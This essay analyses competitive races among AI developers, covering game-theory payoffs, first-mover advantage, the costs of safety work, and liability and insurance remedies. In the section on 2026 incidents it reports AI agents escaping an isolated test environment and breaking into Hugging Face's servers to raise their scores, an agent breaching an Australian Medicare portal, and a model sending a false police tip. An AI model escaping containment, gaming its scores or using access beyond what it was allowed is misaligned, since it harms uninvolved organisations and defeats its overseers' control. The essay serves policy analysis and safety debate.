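# Races that reward speed and costs pushed onto others, and whether shared baselines can counter them

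## What a race to the bottom is and what a shared baseline is

A race to the bottom is competition in which each side lowers its standards because the others do, until everyone's standards are lower than most of them wanted. Economists and lawyers apply the term to tax rates, labour laws, pollution rules and company charters. In AI, the standards are mostly precautions: how thoroughly a developer (a company or state project that builds AI models) tests a model, and whether it will delay or abandon one that tests badly. A common proposal for stopping such a race is a shared baseline, a minimum standard that applies to every competitor by agreement or by law.

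The worry is mainstream. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts rated AI risks, includes "competitive dynamics," in which developers or states rush out AI systems for strategic or economic advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first.

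### Where the phrase comes from

The idea of a race to the bottom began with company law. In *Liggett v. Lee*, a 1933 U.S. Supreme Court case about a Florida tax on chain stores, Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent included a history of how American states came to let corporations grow so large. For much of the nineteenth century, states capped the capital a company could raise and limited what it could do. Then some smaller states, eager for the fees, removed the safeguards from their incorporation laws and advertised for customers. A company could get its charter from New Jersey and do all its business elsewhere.

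Brandeis wrote that the race between states to attract corporations "was one not of diligence, but of laxity." New York removed its cap on corporate capital in 1890, after companies had begun leaving for New Jersey. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric because the company would otherwise have moved to New Jersey too, and the state loosened its law again later that year. New Jersey still attracted companies, chartering 1,336 corporations with more than two billion dollars of total authorized capital in the first seven months of 1899.

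By his account, the big industrial states acted because they thought the limits were futile, not because they thought the limits were bad. Any company that disliked the limits could incorporate elsewhere.

Brandeis's history of the charter trade doesn't contain the words "race to the bottom", though people often credit him with them. The law professor William Cary updated the image in a 1974 *Yale Law Journal* article about Delaware, in which he argued for national standards of corporate governance. A national standard is a shared baseline in the sense used above, because no state can undercut it.

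Brandeis and Cary were writing about governments that lower their rules to compete for companies. Competition between companies has a similar structure, but the companies reduce the precautions they take under whatever rules exist. The two kinds of competition can also reinforce each other, since a government that relaxes its rules to attract firms leaves those firms freer to take fewer precautions.

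### Costs that fall on outsiders

Competition can benefit other people even when all the competitors would prefer to stop. In a price war, for example, customers pay less. A race to the bottom on safety is different because it creates what economists call a negative externality, which is harm to people who did not choose the action that caused it and are not compensated.

Pollution is the textbook case. Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?* that a factory owner weighs the direct costs and profits of production but leaves out the neighbours' health bills. The private cost of production is then lower than the social cost, which includes everyone's losses, so the factory produces too much. Helbling describes two classic remedies. Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of the harm, so that the owner bears its full cost. Ronald Coase pointed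 out in 1960 that the people affected might instead negotiate with the polluter. A landlord, for example, might pay the factory to pollute less. But Coase's solution requires clear property rights, low bargaining costs, and equal information on both sides.

AI fits those conditions badly. The people an unsafe model might hurt are scattered and have little way of knowing which tests a developer skipped.

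### Two firms and a market worth 100

A small invented example shows how the pieces fit together. Two firms share a market worth 100. If both are careful, each gets 50. If one is hasty and the other careful, the hasty firm arrives first and takes 80, which leaves 20. If both are hasty, neither gets ahead and they are back to 50 each. Each hasty firm also causes harm of 40, of which it bears 5 itself and outsiders bear 35. Subtracting the harm gives these results:

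| Choices | Firm A | Firm B | Outsiders | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| A hasty, B careful | 75 | 20 | −35 | 60 |
| A careful, B hasty | 20 | 75 | −35 | 60 |
| Both hasty | 45 | 45 | −70 | 20 |

If firm B is careful, firm A gets 75 from haste and 50 from care. If B is hasty, A gets 45 from haste and 20 from care. Haste is better by 25 in both cases, because A wins 30 more of the market by hurrying and bears only 5 of the harm. A therefore doesn't need to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs, so both hurry and each gets 45, although each would have got 50 if both had been careful.

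That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. A firm that turned careful by itself would drop from 45 to 20. The example is also a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known puzzle in game theory. In it, two arrested suspects each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of its payoffs, which from best to worst are defecting alone, joint cooperation, joint defection and cooperating alone. In this example, those payoffs are 75, 50, 45 and 20. News coverage now makes the comparison with AI too, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

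Each firm loses 5 from the race, while outsiders lose 70. The firms have a reason to want it to end, but a much weaker one than outsiders have.

If a rule requires both firms to be careful, and both follow it, each firm gets 50 and outsiders lose nothing. The firms still compete for customers, but they can no longer do it by rushing. Compared with the race, the firms gain 5 each, or 10 together, and everybody else gains 70.

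The rule has to bind both firms and be enforced. If it binds only A, then A gets 20 and B gets 75, and A would have been better off with no rule. If the firms only promise to be careful, the payoffs stay the same and each can still gain 25 by breaking its word. If every breach is caught, a penalty of more than 25 would remove the temptation. If an inspector catches only half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 50. A rule so lax that a hasty firm already complies changes nothing. So a baseline has to be judged on its coverage (who is bound), its level (how strict it is), its verification (who checks) and its penalty (what a firm loses when caught).

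### The argument applied to AI

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), an early paper by three people then at OpenAI, argues that most companies have reasons to make safe products, but that these reasons are all weaker in AI. Customers usually avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages, and regulators impose fines. But buyers can't judge how safe a complex AI model is, and the developer may not know either. Much of the harm falls on third parties, and there was little regulation aimed at AI when the paper was written.

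Competition then makes things worse. Suppose the first company to finish gets the largest reward, the second gets less, and the third less still. A company that moves money and time from safety into speed improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to do the same. If they all do, they end up roughly where they started relative to each other, but with riskier systems. Askell and her co-authors call this a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. Companies cooperate, in their sense, when they maintain an acceptable level of precaution, and they can still compete over everything else.

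They also address the objection that drug companies gain from getting to market early too, yet don't race to the bottom on the safety of medicines. The most plausible explanation, they think, is that regulation, liability, self-regulation and market pressure have together made safety failures expensive for the companies responsible, which raises the "bottom" to a level most people accept. On that view, the bottom was too low for AI in 2019.

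Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in a table like the one above. *High trust* is the probability a company assigns to its rival being careful. *Shared upside* is the value of both being careful, the 50 in the example. *Low exposure* means a careful company loses little if its rival is hasty, so the 20 should be higher. *Low advantage* means a company gains little by being the only hasty one, so the 75 should be lower. *Shared downside* means a race in which every company is hasty looks bad to all of them, so the 45 should be lower.

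Trust is the factor people reach for first, and the example shows its limits. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is careful. Care then pays if

50*p* + 20(1 − *p*) > 75*p* + 45(1 − *p*).

The left side is 20 + 30*p* and the right side is 45 + 30*p*, so taking care is never the better choice, even for a firm that is certain its rival will take care. Efforts to build trust can help only if the payoffs in the table change. Suppose customers desert a firm that is caught being the only hasty one, so that it gets 40 instead of 75. Taking care is then the better choice when *p* is above five sevenths, or about 71%.

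*Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the paper, gives examples from other industries. Manufacturers had to give up lead solder to sell electronics in the European Union, so those that complied had little to fear from competitors that didn't and couldn't sell there (low exposure). A company that departs from the USB connector standard makes a plug that fits almost nothing (low advantage). After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American nuclear industry set up and paid for a private body to evaluate its plants, because one failure had hurt the whole industry (shared downside).

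The USB standard more or less enforces itself because a firm that breaks it harms itself. Safety testing of AI models lacks that incentive. A model whose developer skipped half the tests works with other products just as well as one whose developer ran them all, and it may have come out sooner. The lead rule, which controls entry to a market, looks like the closer comparison for AI testing.

### Four premises

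The argument depends on four premises: being first brings an advantage, safety work slows a firm down, others bear much of the harm, and rivals copy each other's behavior. The two-firm example assumes all four, and changing its numbers shows how much each one matters.

If being first were worth little, there would be no race. A hasty firm that took 54 of the market instead of 80 would have 49 after bearing its 5 of harm, less than the 50 it would have had from care. A careful firm facing a hasty rival would keep 46, more than the 45 it would have if it were hasty too. Askell and her co-authors concede that being first may be worth this little. They describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and say that a collective action problem is "far from a foregone conclusion". Companies that arrive late can learn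 from the leader's research and mistakes, and they often do better than the pioneer. Where the advantage of being first is very large, more competitors may make things worse, according to a formal model covered in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

A race to the bottom on safety can only happen if safety slows a company down, or at least takes away something that a competitor values. Testing takes time and staff. Precautions can also reduce performance, as when a self-driving car has a lower top speed, or revenue, as when a company refuses to build a lucrative face recognition system. If a careful firm could release its product as early as a hasty one, the hasty firm would gain nothing and still bear its share of the harm. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, thinks that competition has instead improved safety,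 because the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means getting a model to behave as intended. That is plausible for the kinds of safety that customers notice, since a model that ignores instructions is a poor product, but less obvious for precautions that mainly protect people who never use the model.

A race also requires outsiders to bear enough of the harm. In the example, a firm gains an extra 30 from haste whatever its rival does, so haste benefits the firm as long as it bears less than 30 of the 40 in harm, and it bears only 5. If it had to bear all 40, it would end up with 40 by being hasty against a careful rival and 50 by being careful too, and the race would stop without any rule about precautions. Askell and her co-authors cite software that courts use to assess defendants before trial, which harms the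 defendants rather than its buyers when it is biased.

Finally, a race requires rivals to answer haste with haste. If B stays careful while A cuts corners, outsiders lose 35 instead of 70, and there is no race. In the table, B gains 25 by cutting corners too, so we would expect it to follow. But the table describes a single encounter, and real companies meet repeatedly. Each can threaten to cut corners permanently if the other does, and the threat may keep both careful. John Nash noted in the early 1950s that such a strategy is an equilibrium when nobody knows which round will be the last. For this reason, Askell and her co-authors think single-encounter tables tend to be too pessimistic.

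With the numbers used here, though, the threat is weak. A firm that stops cooperating gains 25 at once and then loses only 5 in each later round, so the threat deters it only if it expects at least five more rounds. The threat also requires each firm to see what the other has done, and Askell and her co-authors admit that it may not be clear whether a company is keeping an agreement.

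## What being first is worth and what safety costs

In the two-firm example, a firm that rushed gained an extra 30 of the market. That number was invented, and the argument depends heavily on it, so it matters how much being first is actually worth to an AI company and how much its precautions cost.

### Where the reward comes from

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), an economics paper about when firms release risky AI, gives several reasons why an early company might keep its lead. Customers who have built a model into their work, or who use an AI agent that has learned their habits, lose time when they switch. Their prompts and corrections also give the developer data for improving the model, and a better model attracts more customers. But the paper cites other economists who argue that this data advantage fades when rivals can get the same data or when extra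 data soon stops helping.

The cost of training the best models is rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer companies, and one that falls behind may be unable to pay for its next attempt. A company that looks like the leader also finds it easier to raise capital and hire scarce researchers. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs figure of more than $7 trillion for spending on AI over the next five years. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and she reports that they face pressure to keep producing better models to justify their valuations.

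AI differs from other fields in that models help build their successors. A developer with better in-house models can build the next ones faster, and could in principle keep pulling further ahead. In its share prospectus, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic attributes a "large and growing share" of its code, and more and more of its research, to its own models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole prospectus, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that this loop is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

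### Why pressure peaks when rivals are level

How hard these rewards push a company depends on how much extra effort would help it win. Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, defines competitive pressure as a slope that measures how much a company's chance of winning rises when it puts in slightly more effort and its rivals' efforts stay the same. The slope is steep between evenly matched rivals. It is flat in a lottery, and nearly flat for a company so far ahead or behind that a bit more effort won't change the result.

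In a common formula for contests, a small increase in a company's lead raises its chance of winning most when it is level with its rival. Let *d* be the company's lead (negative if it is behind), and let its chance of winning be *w* = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). The slope is *w*(1 − *w*), which is 0.25 when the chance is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90%, and about 0.01 when it is 99%. If skipping a safety test adds 0.1 to *d*, a company level with its rival gains 2.5 percentage points, and one with a 90% chance gains less than one.

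What those points are worth depends on the gap between first and second prize. For a market worth 100, skipping the test gains a company this much on average:

| Split between first and second | Level rivals | 90% favourite | 99% favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–0 (winner takes all) | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 80–20 (shared unequally) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 54–46 (soon copied) | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

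Evenly matched companies' incentive to skip the test is more than twelve times as strong in a winner-take-all market as in one where the second company soon catches up.

Choi and colleagues model how the reward for being first affects when firms release a technology. Two firms each have a technology that may be unsafe. Each can release it in the first of two periods, or test it in the first and release it in the second. If only one firm releases early and its technology proves safe, that firm keeps a share *k* of the market in the second period and the latecomer gets 1 − *k*. They define a race to the bottom as both firms releasing early even though they would make more money between them by waiting. This becomes more likely as *k* rises.

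A made-up example shows how their model works. Suppose each technology has a 10% chance of being unsafe, independently of the other. A safe one earns 1 per period for a firm with the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs the firm 12. An untested release then loses 0.3 on average in the first period (0.9 − 1.2). Suppose also that testing catches every fault and that both periods count equally. A firm would then release early only to hold a share *k* later instead of half, which matters only if both technologies are safe, an 81% chance. If the rival waits, early release pays when 0.81(*k* − 0.5) > 0.3, so *k* has to exceed 0.87. If the rival releases early, the two firms split the first-period market and the expected loss, so each loses 0.15 and *k* only has to exceed 0.69.

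At the 80–20 split, each firm would rush if it expected the other to, but not otherwise. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". At 54–46, both firms would wait whatever they expected the other to do.

Being second can even be better than being first. If in-house tests are poor and the two technologies are likely to share the same flaws, a firm learns a lot by watching what happens to its rival's customers. In the model, firms then release early less often than would be best for them, because each hopes the other will go first.

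### How long leads in AI last

The argument that an early lead lasts depends mainly on customers staying. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, but argues that switching costs don't fade in the same way. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which customers have built into the systems they use to test and release software. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says the company needs to become so embedded in its clients that switching is almost impossible. His statement doesn't show that Anthropic has achieved this.

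Anthropic's rise counts against this view, because Anthropic wasn't first. OpenAI's ChatGPT came out months before Claude, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, according to figures from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the next. Growth of 144% in three months could hardly have continued, but Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter, and he connects this with a period when its models were weaker relative to others. Anthropic also cut prices and offered discounts, which it would not have needed to do if its customers couldn't leave. Nolan reports that these took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the two quarters.

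Rivals also match each other's releases very quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first, and Google's best model tied with an Anthropic model just below them (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In early November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had joined it at the top by 17 November, when Epoch published Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The leader can also vary by skill. When the earlier GPT-6 Astra led the overall index, it set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

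Behind these companies come the open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the day on which each major open-weight model became available and looked back to the day when a public proprietary model first reached the same score. Several leading releases were about two to six months behind:

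| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical lag of open models behind closed ones at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can handle. It found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. This is often close enough for customers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that two open-weight models could do many of the same programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich, and described an industry fear that models will become a commodity.

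Some of this catching up may come from copying. The U.S. science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If he is right, Moonshot's progress relied partly on work that Anthropic paid for.

All these comparisons cover public models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, and a loop in which models build better models would show up inside a company first. Short public leads are therefore only weak evidence against that loop. They are better evidence about the advantage that being first brings in ordinary customers and data, and they suggest that a company has to win that advantage again every few months.

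A prize like that can still produce a lot of pressure. A short lead makes each release worth less, which moves a company down the first table. But the leading companies are also nearly level, which keeps them in its left-hand column, and the sums are very large. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averages about $185 million a day. If releasing a model a month late cost it a tenth of that month's sales, it would lose about $550 million.

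### What precautions cost

Delay is the most important drawback of safety work in a race, and developers publish little about it. OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was giving some testers days for work it had once allowed months for. Competition is an obvious explanation, though better testing tools could account for some of the change. Six months is nearly three times the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed at its release. If a developer held back a finished model for six months today, anyone might be able to download an equally good one before it came out.

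Safety measures also use computing power. Developers often run classifiers, additional models that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content, and these sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported a system that added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. The company's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a redesign that needed one fortieth of the computing of a simpler classifier and refused 0.05% of real traffic. An overhead of nearly a quarter is a serious handicap for a company short of chips, but the redesign shows that engineering can remove most of such an overhead fairly quickly.

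A precaution can also make the model itself less capable. Moonshot measured this loss for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. It also trained a version with that material left in, for comparison. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of tasks and the released one solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

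A competing open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, scored 85.7% on the same test, so the precaution moved Moonshot from ahead of a direct rival to behind it on that one skill. The damage is hard to see in its other results. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just under Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well above GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On 3 December it led all open-weight models on the general index that Raschka used.

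The precaution was also modest. Kimi K3, the previous model, had solved only 33.3% of the hacking tasks. The uncut version improved on that by 57.2 points and the released one by 47.7, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. Cutting the score back to 33.3% might have reduced general programming ability far more, since finding a flaw and fixing it take much the same knowledge. The example shows that a company under heavy competition will give up a little capability for safety, but it doesn't show how much a company would have to give up to reduce risk by a large amount.

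### When safety and speed stop conflicting

Some safety work pays for itself because customers want it. Rolfes counts trust and accuracy among the things Anthropic needs to keep its customers, and Moonshot advertised that the share of false claims on its own stress test had fallen from 23.4% to 8.3%. A bank that uses a model to read contracts will pay for that improvement. Companies don't need a rule to make them do such work, and it is the strongest part of Rinehart's argument that competition has made AI safer.

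Customers don't always want safety, even for themselves. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, only 2% of buyers took them. Customers have even less reason to pay for a precaution that protects strangers. A company choosing a programming assistant gains nothing when the assistant refuses to help somebody else write malware, and loses a little each time the assistant refuses to help with a legitimate security test.

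Dafoe suggests defining safety, for this purpose, as whatever remains after setting aside the parts that help a developer win. On that definition safety always conflicts with speed, but the remainder can shrink. Cheaper classifiers shrink it, as does testing a model during training, if the tests then delay the release by days instead of months. A safeguard can even protect a lead. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a rival that trained on Claude's answers would have found few examples of that skill to copy. The Decoder offers this as one explanation for Kimi K3's weak results in cyberattack tests. It would also fit the longer lag that Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, although open-weight developers may have put less work into that skill.

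A company will run a test if the extra sales, plus the harm to itself that the test prevents, are worth more than the market it expects to lose by running it. Suppose a test brings in 1 from customers who value it and prevents harm of 0.2 to the company, for a total benefit of 1.2. In the 80–20 market, a company level with its rival would lose 1.5 of market by running the test, so it skips it. A 90% favourite would lose only 0.5, so it runs the test. If latecomers could catch up fast enough to make the split 54–46, level rivals would lose just 0.2, and both would run the test without any rule.

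## How the harm comes to fall on others

In the two-firm example, the race would have stopped if each firm had borne all the harm it caused. A real company pays for harm to other people only if somebody can make it pay, and victims often go uncompensated, for several reasons.

### Why victims go unpaid

Sometimes the law doesn't require anyone to pay. Courts are often reluctant to make a manufacturer pay for a crime that a stranger commits with its product, and much of the harm people fear from AI would come from such crimes. When an AI agent acts by itself, its developer might also try to blame the AI. California's AB 316 rules out that defence, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

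Even when the law clearly requires whoever caused a harm to pay for it, the victim has to find out who that was. The victim of a computer virus may never learn which model helped to write it, or whether the criminal could have managed without help. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that economists used to treat culprits who can't be found and culprits who can't pay as the same problem. The two need different remedies. If victims can prove only one case in ten, a court could award ten times the harm in that case, so that on average the company would pay for the harm it causes. But a larger award achieves nothing if the company can't pay the original sum.

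Harm can also be spread too thinly for victims to sue individually. If an accident costs ten million people $50 each, the total is $500 million, but no victim will hire a lawyer over $50. Group lawsuits help when the victims' cases are similar enough for a court to hear them together.

Delay also makes damages count for less in a company's decisions. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year treats $100 of damages due in twenty years as about $15 today. By then the company may no longer exist, and the executives who made the decision have probably left.

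Customers can protect themselves better than strangers can, because they can refuse to buy, but only if they can judge what they are buying. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to show how quality can disappear when buyers can't judge it. Suppose a well-tested AI model is worth $120 to a buyer and a poorly tested one $80, and testing costs $25 per buyer. If buyers can't tell them apart and think half of all models are well tested, they will pay $100 for either. A developer that tests gets the same price as one that doesn't but spends $25 more per buyer, so it stops testing. Eventually every model is worth only $80, even though buyers would have paid up to $40 more for testing that costs $25.

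Large business partners can protect themselves by contract. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's share prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. A stranger whose website an AI agent attacks has no contract in which to negotiate such protection.

### Who bore the costs in 2026

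Several incidents in 2026 harmed organisations that had no part in the work that caused them. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. It emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the message the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

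OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, but the Australian public still paid for a taskforce, a government review and an investigation by security staff, some of whom worked overnight. The prime minister said the company had taken "way too long" to tell anyone, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

The Philadelphia police waited almost as long to hear about a smaller incident. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which was making up and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website. The tip was recorded as spam and never reached the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police first learned of it 81 days later, when Anthropic notified them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police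 says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). Spam screening on the victim's side prevented most of the possible harm.

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, looking for data that would raise their scores. OpenAI agents had already taken over some users' accounts on the site as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (September 2026).

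Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million in computing power to build defences. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The records matter as much as the computing power, because a victim needs them to work out what it has lost.

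Two lawsuits followed, neither filed by Hugging Face. In September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a California court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. The group has little connection to the case and seeks no damages, but it argues that it may sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. It alleges in its complaint that OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers meant to stop dangerous hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

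California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had created a public nuisance, meaning harm to the community as a whole. Such a suit partly solves the problem of scattered victims, since one official can act for all of them. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes and to impose penalties based on OpenAI's earnings from the high-risk parts of its business. Such penalties could remove the reward for haste without anyone having to calculate the total harm. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for problems that other major developers have also had.

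These incidents show who was harmed, but they don't show that competition caused the harm, since a company with no rivals might also have run careless tests. The incidents also reveal an incentive not to look for breaches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and the search brought it a political scandal in Australia. A company that never searches has less to disclose, unless the victim notices the intrusion or the law requires the company to search.

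### An accident larger than the company

OpenAI could afford to pay for all the damage described so far. Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic, calls the economic damage in the Hugging Face case minimal. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a guess, but if damage reached that scale, a liable company might not have the money to pay for it.

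Lawyers call someone who can't pay a court's award in full "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects precautions. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because that is all a court can take. In one of his examples, an electricity company with $100 million in assets can build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company may build the plant even if it isn't worth the risk, and then spend too little on safety.

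Suppose an AI developer can delay a release by a month to do more testing. The delay costs it $1 billion in profit and lowers the chance of a $500 billion accident from 3% to 2%. That reduces the expected harm by $5 billion, five times the cost of the delay. But if the company can lose at most $50 billion, the delay saves it only $0.5 billion on average. It therefore releases early, which makes it $0.5 billion better off on average and everyone else $4.5 billion worse off.

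With these numbers, a company would wait if it had more than $100 billion to lose. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at more than that, so the example fits a smaller developer better. The largest companies would be in the same position if the accident could cost $5 trillion and the delay cost $10 billion. A company can also reduce what it has to lose, for instance by moving risky work into a subsidiary that owns very little.

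The limit on the company's losses also removes its reason to make a disaster smaller. A safeguard that cut an accident's damage from $500 billion to $60 billion would save other people $440 billion but save the company nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it.

### What would make the company wait

The company will wait if waiting saves it more than the $1 billion the month costs. The table shows how much it would save under different arrangements, assuming insurers charge exactly the average loss they expect to pay.

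| Arrangement | What waiting saves the company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, with $50 billion to lose | $0.5 billion | Releases early |
| Liability, with $500 billion to lose | $5 billion | Waits |
| Compulsory full insurance, insurer can see the delay | $5 billion | Waits |
| Compulsory full insurance, insurer can't see the delay | Nothing | Releases early |
| A rule requiring the month, with a certain $1 billion fine | $1.5 billion | Waits |

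A law that makes the company liable for all $500 billion moves it from the first row to the second only if the company has the money or someone else guarantees payment.

An insurer could do that. Full cover would cost $15 billion if the company released early and $10 billion if it waited, so the company would wait. If the model wasn't worth a $10 billion premium, the company might drop the project, which would be the right decision. But it wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because nine tenths of the premium would cover losses it would never bear, and that is the argument for making the insurance compulsory.

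If the insurer can't tell whether the company waited, it charges the same premium either way, and the company no longer loses anything in an accident. The company then has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, makes the same distinction for compulsory cover, and warns that such requirements can shut out companies with few assets whose work would have been worthwhile. An AI insurer could easily check a release date, but would find it much harder to judge whether a month of testing had been any good.

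The type of liability matters too. The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. If the court's standard includes the month of testing, a company that waits owes nothing even if there is an accident. One that releases early faces a 3% chance of losing $50 billion, or $1.5 billion on average, so waiting is cheaper. Shavell's 1986 paper found that, because careful companies owe nothing, negligence gives those that can't pay for all the harm they cause a stronger reason to take care. But this advantage depends on courts knowing what proper care is, and AI developers have few settled standards for a court to use.

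A fixed rule can work even if the company couldn't pay for a catastrophe. Releasing early gains the company only $0.5 billion, so if the regulator always catches a breach, a fine just above that is enough, and a company worth $50 billion can pay it. But the regulator has to choose the right delay. If a month's delay lowered another model's risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $0.5 billion and still cost $1 billion. A third model might need three months.

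Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and it avoids the expense of inspecting everyone. Those are good reasons to rely on it for ordinary AI failures that affect identifiable customers. Very large or untraceable harm favours regulation, because the company may be unable to pay or may escape a lawsuit. Developers probably do know more about their models than regulators, but the incidents of 2026 suggest they can go weeks without knowing what those models have done.

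Shavell (1983) concluded in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. For example, a rule could require every company to take at least one month, and liability would give a company that knew its model was unusually dangerous some reason to take longer.

### Whether insurers will take the risk

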